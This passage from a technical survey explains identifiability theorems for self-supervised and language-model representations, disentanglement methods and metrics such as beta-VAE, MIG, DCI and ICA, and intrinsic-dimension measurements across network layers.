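where f gives vectors of length 1, the sum runs over x′ and a number of unrelated images, and τ is a constant. Zimmermann and colleagues analysed this loss in 2021 on the assumption that the true factors are spread evenly over a sphere and that the second view differs from the first in every direction equally. Their conclusion is that the network recovers the factors up to a rotation. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, object that nobody can check the assumption about directions without already knowing the factors. It also looks wrong for ordinary distortions, since cropping an image moves the object a good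 deal and leaves its colour alone.

For predictive training, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, offer a more general account. They point out that maximising the information two views share can't identify anything by itself, because shared information stays the same under any invertible relabelling of the representations. What pins the representation down is a simple model P of how representations should be distributed. If R is the distribution that the encoder really produces for pairs (z, z′), training maximises

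−KL(R ‖ P) = average of log P(z, z′) + entropy of R

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The average rewards pairs that fit the model, and the entropy keeps the encoder from sending everything to one point.

Mikulasch and Zenke's theorem has three assumptions. Both the true factors and the model's representation must follow a predictable path plus Gaussian noise of constant shape; the encoder must give different inputs different representations; and the predictions must cover the whole representation space. At the optimum, the network then recovers the true factors up to an affine map, meaning a linear map plus a shift. A curved relabelling of the factors would distort the Gaussian shape of the prediction errors. Forcing the errors to stay Gaussian therefore makes the relabelling affine around each prediction, and since the predictions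 cover the whole space, it is affine everywhere. Mikulasch and Zenke tested this on swirl-distorted images of a dot that followed a noisy nonlinear path. Without labels, the network learned a representation from which a linear fit explained 94% of the variance in the dot's true position.

### What next-word prediction fixes

A theorem by Roeder and colleagues from 2021 covers language models and needs no assumption about hidden factors at all. A language model multiplies its last layer's activations η(x) for a text x by a vector t(y) for each possible next word y, and a softmax turns the results into probabilities. For any word y and a reference word y₀,

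log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = (t(y) − t(y₀))·η(x)

If two networks give the same probabilities, the left-hand sides agree, so the right-hand sides must agree too. Write this down for as many words as the layer has dimensions, D, and stack the word differences into matrices T and T′ for the two networks. Then Tη(x) = T′η′(x), and hence

η(x) = T⁻¹T′η′(x)

So one network's last layer is a fixed linear transformation of the other's. The proof needs D linearly independent word differences. This condition is mild because a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens is usually much larger than D. If the condition fails, T has no inverse, and changes to the last layer in some directions don't affect the output. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that even a perfect next-word predictor's representations can vary freely in such directions.

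If a linear probe can read a property in one network, another linear probe can read it equally well in the other, because a fixed linear transformation relates their representations. But that transformation can be any invertible matrix, so the theorem doesn't support interpreting single neurons, and it doesn't establish whether either network has recovered the true factors behind the data.

### The same answer every time, or the right one?

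Nelson and colleagues give these two achievements separate names. Training is statistically identifiable if any two networks f and f′ that reach the best possible loss have the same representation up to a simple map h, with an error of at most ε on practically every input:

‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε

It is structurally identifiable if the representation matches the true factors u(x) in the same sense:

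‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε

Fitting a straight line to data from a curve shows the difference between statistical and structural identifiability. With enough data the fit always gives the same slope, so the slope is statistically identifiable, but it isn't structurally identifiable because the real relationship isn't a line. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability (for reasonable choices of h), but not the reverse. Roeder's theorem proves only statistical identifiability. The results on time structure, contrastive pairs and latent distribution matching prove structural identifiability, so they must all assume something about how the data arose.

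Much of *Statistical and Structural Identifiability* concerns layers from which the network computes its output nonlinearly, such as the middle of an autoencoder or an early layer of a language model, which Roeder's argument can't reach. Call the part of the network before the layer the encoder f and the part after it the decoder g. The main requirement is that g roughly preserves distances. For nearby representations z and z′,

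‖z − z′‖/(1 + L) ≤ ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖z − z′‖

If L is 0, the decoder preserves distances exactly. If L is 0.1, it may stretch or shrink them by about 10%.

Now take two trained networks that produce the same outputs, so that g(f(x)) = g′(f′(x)). Running the first decoder forwards and the second one backwards turns the first network's representation into the second's. Each decoder distorts distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, so the combined map distorts them by at most (1 + L)². A map that preserves all distances has to be a rigid motion, that is, some combination of rotation, reflection and shift. An existing theorem in geometry says that a map which nearly preserves distances lies close to a rigid motion. The two representations therefore agree up to a rigid motion with an error of at most

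ε = c_D √(2L + L²) Δ

where Δ is the diameter of the representation (the largest distance between any two of its points) and c_D depends only on the number of dimensions D. The expression 2L + L² is simply (1 + L)² − 1.

The result is elegant, but the bound is very weak. The constant is about 2.5 in one dimension and 18.8 in three, and real layers have hundreds of dimensions. With three dimensions and L = 0.1, the permitted error is 8.6 times the diameter of the representation, which allows practically any disagreement. The bound falls below one diameter only if L is under about 0.0014, which means the decoder may distort distances by at most 0.14%. The theorem also assumes that the representations fill a convex region, one without gaps or dents, whereas Bengio and colleagues had expected natural data to come in several separate pieces.

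The direction of the prediction may still be right even where the bound is uninformative. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small autoencoders on unlabelled images of handwritten digits, using the activation function to control how much the decoders could distort distances. Pairs with less distortion agreed more closely after the best rigid alignment. They concede that the distance condition is hard to test in large networks, but note that several common techniques for stabilising training bring networks closer to meeting it.

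### From a rigid motion to the factors

Two representations that match up to a rigid motion can still differ by the rotation described at the start of this discussion. Nelson and colleagues remove that rotation by running linear ICA on the learned representation. If ICA has a clear best solution, the representations of two trained networks then match up to the order and signs of their coordinates, again with some error.

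Going from agreement to the true factors requires conditions on the data as well. The factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data must itself roughly preserve distances, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly. Under these conditions, an autoencoder followed by ICA approximately recovers the factors without labels. The conditions exclude the impossibility theorem's counterexamples, so the two results are consistent. One counterexample stretches evenly spread factors into bell curves, rotates them and squeezes them back. This distorts distances badly near the edges, so the distance condition rules it out. A plain rotation preserves distances, but ICA can detect it because the factors are non-Gaussian.

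Images of the toy squares fit the distance condition well when only position varies. Moving a square slightly to the right lights up a thin strip of pixels on one side and darkens a strip on the other. The number of changed pixels depends on the square's size, not its position, so equal steps in position make equal changes to the image. But a square twice as tall changes twice as many pixels per step, so the process preserves distances only roughly once size varies as well. Colour fits the condition less well still, because recolouring a large square changes far more pixels than recolouring a small one.

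The structural theorem also requires perfect reconstruction. An autoencoder that fills in hidden patches can't reconstruct them exactly, so this theorem doesn't cover it, although the statistical one can. ICA improved the separation of factors on synthetic benchmarks, which is some evidence that the method works even where the bound is uninformative.

### Linear recovery, distortion and one factor per neuron

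Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask what happens when a layer has more or fewer dimensions than there are factors. They train their networks with labels. An unknown invertible process turns the factors z into an input, and the true probabilities of the labels are softmax(W*z), so the log-odds between any two labels are linear in the factors. The network computes activations h(z) and predicts softmax(Uh(z)), where U is a learned matrix. The outcome depends on n′, the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels, which equals the rank of W* after centring.

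If the layer has at least n′ dimensions, every optimal network satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W*

so its activations are linear in the factors, except for a part ν(z) that the output ignores and that can be anything. The proof compares log-odds just as Roeder's does, but with the true process in place of the second network.

If the layer has fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt set n′ to 8 and tried layers of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 dimensions. A flexible encoder matched the true label probabilities better than a linear one at every size below 8, and both matched them almost perfectly at 8 and 10. Training a layer that is too small therefore favours distorting the factors, and a linear probe will then miss some of the structure.

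One theorem shows that, under certain conditions, each neuron represents exactly one factor. The main conditions are that factors and activations can't be negative, that there are as many neurons as factors, and that training selects the network with the lowest energy (the average squared activation) among those that are equally accurate. The total variance of the activations within each class is also fixed, so training can't lower the energy by shrinking every activation.

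A neuron that mixes two factors computes az₁ + bz₂, whose square contains the cross term 2abz₁z₂. Since the weights and factors are never negative, this term adds to the energy unless a or b is zero. For example, if both factors have mean 1 and variance 1, two neurons that carry z₁ and z₂ separately have a total energy of 4. Replacing them with 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂ and 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ keeps the total variance the same but raises the energy to 5.92. If factors could be negative, the cross term could average out to zero, and mixing would then not raise the energy.

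In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, Zhou and Klindt scored how well single neurons matched single factors, with 1 as a perfect match. When they made a random half of the factor values negative, the score fell from 0.994 to 0.049. A network whose activations could be negative still scored 0.968 if training also penalised large weights. So the theorem's conditions are sufficient, but not all of them are necessary.

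They also prove that single factors may be recoverable when there are more factors than dimensions. Suppose only k factors are active at a time, and the labels depend on compressed measurements that differ for any two such sparse combinations. The network then preserves those measurements up to a linear map, and an algorithm that looks for sparse solutions can in principle recover every factor, even though each neuron mixes several, as in superposition. In practice, learning the dictionary of directions without knowing the factors gave a match of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and a lower match with two or three.

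### Does next-word prediction count as classification?

Formally, the linear recovery theorem in *Complete or Sparse* covers next-word prediction. Each possible next word is a class, the output layer has the softmax form the theorem assumes, and the proof doesn't require a person to have supplied the labels. A language model can therefore satisfy the theorem with labels taken from the text, which makes the paper relevant to training without human labels. The theorem doesn't directly cover autoencoders or contrastive learning, which have no classes to predict.

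The harder condition to meet is that the log-odds of the next word be linear in the true factors. The theorem guarantees that the network finds whatever coordinates make the log-odds linear, which may not be the ones a person would name. If the log-odds depended on the square of an object's size, the network would represent the squared size linearly. Nobody has an independent list of the factors behind language to compare with the network's coordinates, and *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) still describes why token prediction learns broadly useful representations as incompletely understood. The text must also determine the factors exactly, which seems doubtful for a short or ambiguous passage.

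The theorem about single neurons applies much less well to language models. It assumes that the class comes first and produces the factors, as when someone thinks of a digit and then draws it. In text, the class is the next word, which comes after the context. The theorem also assumes that all classes are equally common, but a few words make up a large share of any text. Finally, it assumes non-negative activations, which the last layer of a standard transformer doesn't have. The theorem is therefore better evidence about what an image classifier trained with labels could do than about language models.

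### Infinite data, perfect training and a known number of factors

Most of these theorems describe the best possible network on infinite data. A follow-up by the same two researchers who proposed latent distribution matching shows how much can go wrong before that limit. In *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals Under Nuisance* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026), each observation mixes predictable factors with noise that is of no use for prediction. The theorem again promises affine recovery of the factors. The training objective includes an entropy, which has to be estimated from samples, and the simulations compared four estimators. The numbers below are the share of variance in the true factors that a linear fit explained:

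| Entropy estimator | 5 factors | 10 factors | 20 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| Log-determinant of the covariance | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Stein gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The kernel and nearest-neighbour estimators become exact with infinitely many samples, but with 20 factors, a small number for a photograph, they lost from a third to more than half of the variance. The log-determinant still performed well, but it assumes Gaussian representations, which happened to be correct for this data. Two objectives with the same theoretical guarantee can therefore perform very differently in practice.

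It is no safer to assume perfect training. Mikulasch and Zenke say the strongest assumption in their theorem is that training reaches the global optimum. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations without a penalty on large weights, only 3 of 10 runs reached a match of 0.9 between neurons and factors within a million updates, even though the activations were almost perfectly linear in the factors. With the strongest penalty, all 10 runs did. Linear recovery therefore seems fairly easy to achieve, while getting one factor per neuron depends on details of training.

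Being close to the optimum may not be enough for language models either. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Nielsen and colleagues that two models can have nearly the same next-word probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have quite different last layers. This can happen through errors on rare words. If a word's true probability is one in a billion, a model can be wrong about it by a factor of a thousand with hardly any effect on the loss, but the same error is large in the logarithms that Roeder's proof compares.

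Not knowing the number of factors is a further difficulty. In the moving-dot test, the researchers gave the network two dimensions because they knew that the position had two. The follow-up theorem improves on this by allowing the representation to have more dimensions than there are factors, though the spare dimensions may fill up with noise. The theorem about single neurons requires exactly as many dimensions as factors, and linear recovery in classification requires at least n′ dimensions.

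Nobody knows these numbers for photographs or text, or even whether such data has a definite list of factors. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be whether a true sparse process lies behind real data, which they call "perhaps a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle". The statistical results don't depend on the answer, because two networks can agree with each other whether or not a correct list of factors exists. The structural results require such a list, so researchers have mostly tested them on artificial images whose factors were specified by a programmer.

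## Do models designed to separate factors succeed?

Sometimes, but not reliably, and researchers have usually needed to know the true factors to tell which attempts had worked. Most of these models are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which add noise to the representation of an ordinary autoencoder. For each image x, the encoder outputs two numbers per coordinate: a mean μⱼ and a noise level σⱼ. The decoder g doesn't receive the mean itself but a random value near it,

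zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼεⱼ

where εⱼ comes from a standard bell curve. Training uses no labels, and the loss for one image is

‖x − g(z)‖² + β · ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

With β = 1 this is the ordinary VAE. A larger β gives the beta-VAE, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017.

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the noisy code and a standard bell curve, and it penalizes information in the code. A coordinate with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds no penalty, but the decoder gets only noise from it. A useful coordinate needs means that differ between images or small noise, and both add to the penalty. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.1, for example, the penalty is 2.3. At β = 4 that becomes 9.2, so the coordinate is worth using only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than 9.2.

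The standard bell curve has independent coordinates, so a heavier penalty should make the coordinates of the codes more independent too. This doesn't fully explain why each factor would get its own coordinate, because independent Gaussian factors stay independent when rotated. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) gives a more specific reason. When the penalty limits how much information the codes can carry, a network should first encode whatever reduces the error most, and only later the rest. Factors that reduce the error by different amounts should also be encoded with different precision. Since each coordinate has its own noise level, the natural way to do this is to give each factor its own coordinate.

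One experiment tested the order in which a network encodes factors, using dSprites, a standard set of images of white shapes on black that vary in position, size, shape and rotation. As the limit on total information rose, the network encoded only position below 5 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), then added size at about 6 nats, followed by shape and rotation. But this network received the true factors as its input, so the experiment can't show that a network would find them in pixels. In a separate test on unlabelled images of a blurred dot, an ordinary VAE spread the dot's two position factors over four coordinates, while a beta-VAE with β = 150 used two.

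The price of a large β is blurry reconstructions. Averaged over the data, the penalty equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

where I(x; z) is the information that codes carry about images, q(z) is the overall distribution of the codes and p(z) is the standard bell curve. Raising β therefore discourages information as well as dependence. FactorVAE and beta-TCVAE, both from 2018, keep the ordinary VAE loss and add a penalty on dependence alone, the total correlation KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(zⱼ)). It is zero exactly when the coordinates are independent. FactorVAE estimates it by training a second network to tell real codes from codes whose coordinates have been shuffled between images. Beta-TCVAE uses a direct estimate from samples, which is simpler but biased.

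### Two measures of disentanglement

The mutual information gap (MIG) asks whether each factor has one coordinate to itself. For each factor s, take the two coordinates a and b that carry the most information about it, and compute

[I(a; s) − I(b; s)] / H(s)

where H(s) is the factor's entropy, the information needed to specify it. The MIG is the average of this over the factors.

Suppose the toy squares vary only in colour, with two equally likely values (1 bit), and size, with four (2 bits). One coordinate gives the colour exactly, another gives the size exactly, and a spare coordinate shows only whether the size is one of the two larger ones (1 bit). The gap for colour is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, and the gap for size is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The MIG is the average of these gaps, 0.75.

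The DCI disentanglement score starts from the coordinates instead. (DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness.) A researcher fits a predictor of each factor, often a set of decision trees, and records how much it relies on each coordinate. If pₖ is the share of a coordinate's importance that goes to factor k, out of K factors, the coordinate scores

1 + Σₖ pₖ log_K pₖ

which is 1 if the coordinate serves a single factor and 0 if it serves all of them equally. The overall score is an average weighted by each coordinate's importance. In the example it is 1, because even the spare coordinate carries nothing but size.

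The two measures can give the same representation opposite scores. Suppose one coordinate takes eight values, one for each combination of colour and size, and the others hold only noise. The MIG is then a perfect 1, since no other coordinate has any information about either factor. The DCI score is 0, since the one useful coordinate mixes both factors.

MIG and DCI can also disagree about real networks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) compared two networks that looked about equally well separated by eye. The first scored higher on MIG (0.66 against 0.33) and the second scored higher on DCI (0.94 against 0.77), so which network is better depends on the measure. Both measures also need the true factors of thousands of images, which researchers lack for unlabeled data. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic*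 (2025) still relies on labels to match coordinates to factors automatically.

### Twelve thousand models

In the 2019 study that presented their impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues also ran the largest test of these methods. They compared the beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, a VAE whose information limit rises during training, and two versions of a VAE that penalises correlations between coordinates. They trained each of the six methods on seven data sets at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. All the models had the same architecture and ten coordinates, and were trained without labels. Four of the data sets were versions of dSprites, and the others showed cars, toys and simple three-dimensional scenes. The 2020 extension added photographs of a robot arm, which brought the total to more than 14,000 models, and the conclusions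 were the same.

The methods' scores overlapped heavily, and none was consistently best. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. With a lucky seed, a run at a bad setting often beat a run at a good one. The method's 37% share is not small, although people sometimes cite the study as showing that the method hardly matters. Because the seed has such a large effect, a single training run can't be trusted, whatever the method.

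This would matter less if one could pick out the good runs afterwards. Locatello and colleagues tried using quantities that need no labels, such as reconstruction error and total correlation, but found no consistent relationship with disentanglement scores. They also tried choosing settings on one data set whose factors were known and applying them to another. In the 2020 version, these settings did at least as well as a random choice in 59.6% of trials when the disentanglement measure stayed the same, and in 52.7% when it changed too. Even with the same data set and measure but a new seed, the figure was 81.9%.

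The penalties made the noisy codes z less correlated, as intended, but researchers normally use the means μ as the representation. For the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE, a heavier penalty generally made the means more correlated. The exception was a method that penalises correlations between the means directly.

Finally, the study tested whether disentangled representations reduce the need for labels in later tasks, as many researchers had argued. It divided a classifier's accuracy after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. But few of the models were well disentangled, so this is weak evidence about whether a well-disentangled model would need fewer labels.

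### Why the axes line up as often as they do

The impossibility theorem makes it puzzling that these models succeed as often as they do. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) traced their success to a simplification in the encoder. If the encoder could give its noise any shape, rotating the whole representation, noise included, would not change the loss. Standard encoders break this symmetry because they only set a separate noise level for each coordinate, which makes the calculation easier.

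For the squares, suppose an error of one unit in position adds 50 to the squared pixel error, an error of one unit in size adds 2, and the two effects don't interact. Noise with variance a in position and b in size then adds 50a + 2b to the loss. When the noise is small, keeping the information penalty constant means keeping the product ab constant, say at 0.0001. The added loss is then smallest, at 0.2, when a = 0.002 and b = 0.05.

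If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, each coordinate affects position and size equally, so a unit error in either coordinate adds 26 to the loss. The best choice is then a = b = 0.01, which raises the loss by 0.52, more than twice as much as before the rotation. Training therefore favours axes that are at right angles to each other and have very different effects on the image, much as principal component analysis does. If position and size had equal effects, the rotation would not change the loss, and this mechanism would not favour either set of axes.

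Rolínek and colleagues tested the explanation by training networks without labels on dSprites and scoring them with a version of the MIG. The beta-VAE averaged 0.33 and the ordinary VAE 0.21. A beta-VAE that could tilt its noise freely averaged 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. So most of the advantage came from the shortcut rather than the heavier penalty by itself.

However, directions of large variance need not match the true factors. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, argued that the two happen to coincide in the standard benchmarks. They made small changes to every image in dSprites and in Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered rooms, so that the factors stayed the same but other directions gained a little variance. The leading VAE methods then failed to separate the factors, while a method that used the order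 of images in time did as well as before. A good score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about other data. Natural images are unlikely to contain changes designed to defeat a VAE, but their variance still may not line up with their factors.

Distance preservation offers a firmer basis for separating factors. In *When is Unsupervised Disentanglement Possible?*, Horan, Richardson and Weiss (2021) assumed that the process that produces the images preserves small distances exactly (local isometry). This means that JᵀJ = I, where J is the matrix of the image's rates of change with respect to the factors. They proved that, with non-Gaussian factors and unlimited data, two older methods applied in sequence recover the factors. The first runs principal component analysis on each image's nearest neighbours and fits the local maps together into a global one, which matches the factors up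 to a linear transformation. The second, ICA, finds the right axes.

Horan and colleagues tested their method on eight sets of realistic pictures generated by StyleGAN2, each with two known factors. For pictures of cats that varied in fur colour and pose, the average correlation between learned coordinates and true factors was 0.97, compared with 0.39 for one of the autoencoders. The method succeeded on all eight sets, while the autoencoders did no better than principal component analysis. The researchers chose the method's one setting, the number of neighbours, without labels, by taking the value that best preserved local distances.

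The comparison is a bit unfair to the autoencoders, since the VAE among them had collapsed on the cat pictures and encoded almost nothing. A bigger problem is that each set had 3,000 images for only two factors, or about 55 values per factor. Covering six factors as densely would take 27 billion images.

### A plain autoencoder with ICA

Nelson and colleagues replaced the neighbour method with an ordinary autoencoder, which works better with large data sets. They trained it without labels and kept the ICA step, in line with their theory of distance-preserving decoders. They varied only weight decay, a penalty on large weights that also limits how far the decoder can stretch distances.

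They compared it with specialised models on four benchmarks, using a newer measure of modularity, the degree to which each coordinate encodes only one factor. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Method | Shapes3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Beta-VAE | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Beta-TCVAE | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Autoencoder with ICA | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

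ICA made a large difference on the three sets of rendered scenes, where the plain autoencoder with ICA matched or beat the models designed to separate factors. So the autoencoder had already captured much of the structure and mainly lacked the right axes. On MPI3D, the photographs of a robot arm, ICA barely improved modularity. It raised the recoverable share of information about the factors from 0.40 to 0.66, but the beta-VAE reached 0.71.

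The recipe was also worse than the beta-VAE and beta-TCVAE at keeping each factor in a single coordinate, averaging 0.40 against their 0.55 and 0.59. Nelson and colleagues consider this property less important. They took the specialised models' scores from an earlier study and, like that study, used the true factors to choose the best settings. The table therefore compares each method at its best, and the problem of choosing a model without labels remains.

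*Operationalizing Quantized Disentanglement* (2025) uses sudden jumps in how often a factor's values occur as another clue to the right axes. An evenly spread position, for example, has such jumps at the ends of its range. The paper's method, Cliff, beat other unsupervised methods on data with these jumps and was competitive on Shapes3D. The paper leaves real-world data to future work.

### Faces and cells

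Methods that succeed on rendered scenes succeed only partly on natural data. Performance drops on MPI3D, for example, even though a robot arm in a laboratory is still far simpler than a street. Benchmark designers also vary the factors independently, as ICA and most of the VAE penalties assume. In ordinary photographs, factors are correlated. Grey hair is more common on older faces, for instance, and boats are usually on water. A method that forces its coordinates to be independent may therefore have to split or blend the factors a person would name.

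Natural images have no list of true factors to check a model against, so researchers need another standard of comparison. Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, compared network units with neurons. They used existing recordings of 159 neurons in a face-selective area of two macaques, made while the animals viewed 2,100 photographs of human faces. They trained beta-VAEs without labels on mirror images of nearly the same photographs, then used each network's units to predict each neuron's firing rate. Their alignment score is high when the prediction for a neuron relies mostly on a single unit.

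The beta-VAE aligned with the macaque neurons better than every alternative, including an ordinary autoencoder, an ordinary VAE, ICA, a network trained with labels and a hand-built model of faces. It did about as well as subsets of the neurons. When Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons' recordings with random mixtures of them, the alignment fell sharply, so the match concerns individual neurons and not just the information in the whole population.

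They also trained 400 beta-VAEs and ranked them by a label-free measure of disentanglement, which gives higher scores to networks whose units reappear after retraining from a new seed. This ranking correlated with alignment at 0.96. β affects both, which explains part of the correlation, but the relationship also held among networks with the same β. They also estimated a beta-VAE's units from 12 matching neurons and used its decoder to draw faces absent from its training set. The ordinary autoencoder and VAE needed 30 and 27 neurons, respectively, and people judged the beta-VAE's pictures better than the autoencoder's and about as good as the VAE's.

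This is the best evidence that the axes of a beta-VAE mean something outside a benchmark, but it covers a small part of the information in faces. The network found only 11 units. For about 10% of the neurons, a single unit explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the hand-built model. When people chose a label for each unit from 17 options, an average of 32.1% chose the same label, compared with 11.8% by chance. For the least clear unit, agreement was only 10.9%. The photographs were grey, cropped and centred, and Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that current methods work best on large, well-aligned data sets.

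Nelson and colleagues tried their recipe on messier data, microscope images of stained cells. They used OpenPhenom, a large autoencoder trained without labels to fill in hidden patches of such images. They then trained classifiers to detect from its representation whether an experimenter had disrupted a particular gene. Because images also differ between batches for technical reasons, such as the microscope, they tested the classifiers on plates of cells not used for training the classifiers.

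They measured accuracy as the probability that a classifier ranks a random altered sample above a random unaltered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original representation averaged 0.690 over the six genes they reported. Whitening, which removes correlations and equalises variances, raised this average to 0.717, and ICA raised it to 0.733. A random rotation of the whitened representation averaged 0.703.

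The random rotation matters because it keeps all the information and changes only the axes. The classifiers were built from decision trees, which examine one coordinate at a time, so they benefit when individual coordinates carry relevant information. ICA also concentrated the information about the disrupted gene in fewer coordinates. Because the cells' true factors aren't known, the experiment shows only that ICA's coordinates are more useful than random axes, by 0.03 on average, and not that they are the true biological causes.

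## How many dimensions do learned representations occupy?

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary locally, however many coordinates describe them. Researchers can estimate it for any network because, unlike the disentanglement scores, it requires only a layer's activations.

Counting principal components overstates the intrinsic dimension of curved data, because it gives the dimension of a flat space large enough to hold the data. Suppose a small bright dot slides along a row of 64 pixels. The images trace out a curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But the dot lights up different pixels as it moves, so the curve keeps turning in new directions, and principal component analysis needs dozens of components to cover most of the variance.

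Ansuini, Laio and colleagues found the same gap in VGG-16, an image classifier trained with labels (*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, 2019). In its last hidden layer, which has 4,096 neurons, about 200 principal components covered 90% of the variance, but the estimated intrinsic dimension was only about 18. They then generated artificial data with the same variances and correlations as the layer but no other structure. The estimate for these data was about a hundred times higher, so the layer's low estimate depends on curved structure that principal components miss.

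### Two neighbours are enough

Most of the estimates below come from TwoNN or an extension of it. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂.

Suppose the points lie on a d-dimensional surface and are about equally dense everywhere within r₂ of the chosen point. Given r₂, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂. The volume of a d-dimensional ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the probability that the nearest neighbour lies within r₂/m is (1/m)ᵈ. If μ is the ratio r₂/r₁, then

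P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

This is a power law whose exponent is the dimension. The density has dropped out, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. Setting m = eᵗ gives P(log μ > t) = e⁻ᵈᵗ, an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The estimate is therefore

d = 1 / (average of log μ)

If the log ratio averages 0.05 over all the points, the estimate is 1/0.05, or 20. Facco and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the distribution of ratios, which gives the same answer with enough data. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) estimates the dimension from a single ratio μ as log 2 / log μ, which holds when μ is the median. The median ratio is 2 on a line but about 1.035 in 20 dimensions. A median of 1.028 would give 25, so small changes in the ratios change a high estimate substantially.

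Facco and colleagues tested the method on samples of 2,500 points. It estimated 13.91 dimensions for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a "Swiss roll", a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three dimensions. It is less accurate in high dimensions, where its estimates tend to be too low. Ansuini and colleagues treat any estimate above about 20 as a lower bound. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises.

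The answer also depends on how far apart the neighbours are. Facco and colleagues took a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With about 1,000 points, neighbours were far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate was 2. Adding many more points brought neighbours close enough for the noise to matter, and the estimate rose. Facco and colleagues recommend repeating the measurement on smaller and smaller samples and looking for a range where the estimate stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to more distant neighbours. Its estimator, Gride, can compare the distances to a point's 32nd and 64th neighbours, for example, which changes the scale without discarding data.

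### A rise and a fall across the layers

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet labels. In almost all of them, the estimated dimension rose over the early layers and then fell. In the VGG and ResNet families, it peaked between 100 and 120, roughly a third of the way through the network. Estimates for the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 to 25 across the 14 networks, and networks with lower estimates tended to make fewer errors on new images (a correlation of 0.94). In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimate was flat across layers. In a network trained on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, the estimate stayed high in the last hidden layer.

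However, the labels alone could explain the fall. A classifier's last layer only has to tell the categories apart, and ten on-off values are enough to do that for a thousand categories.

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied transformers trained without labels. ESM-2 learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and Image GPT learns to predict the next pixel. In ESM-2, the estimated number of dimensions peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20 in the smallest version and 32 in the largest. It then dropped to between 5 and 7 for more than half of the layers and rose again near the output. In Image GPT, it peaked between 25 and 32, then fell to about 22. Both profiles were nearly flat before training, so a network can develop this rise and fall without labels.

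Valeriani and colleagues also found that similar inputs were closest together where the estimate was low. In the ESM-2 layers with low estimates, about 80% of a protein's nearest neighbours were its distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 40% in the last layer. In the largest Image GPT, the share of neighbours from the same ImageNet class peaked at 35% near the depth where the estimate was lowest. Valeriani and colleagues compare the networks to autoencoders that compress the input into an abstract summary and then decode it. They also suggest using the lowest point of the profile to find, without labels, the best layer for other tasks.

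In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) linked abstraction to the peak instead. They studied five language models of about 7 to 8 billion weights, pretrained to predict the next word. Each model received sequences of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and they recorded the activations at the last token, the only position that can draw on the whole sequence. The estimated dimensions were on the order of 10, although each layer has 4,096 coordinates. In four of the models, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it came later, between layers 17 and 23.

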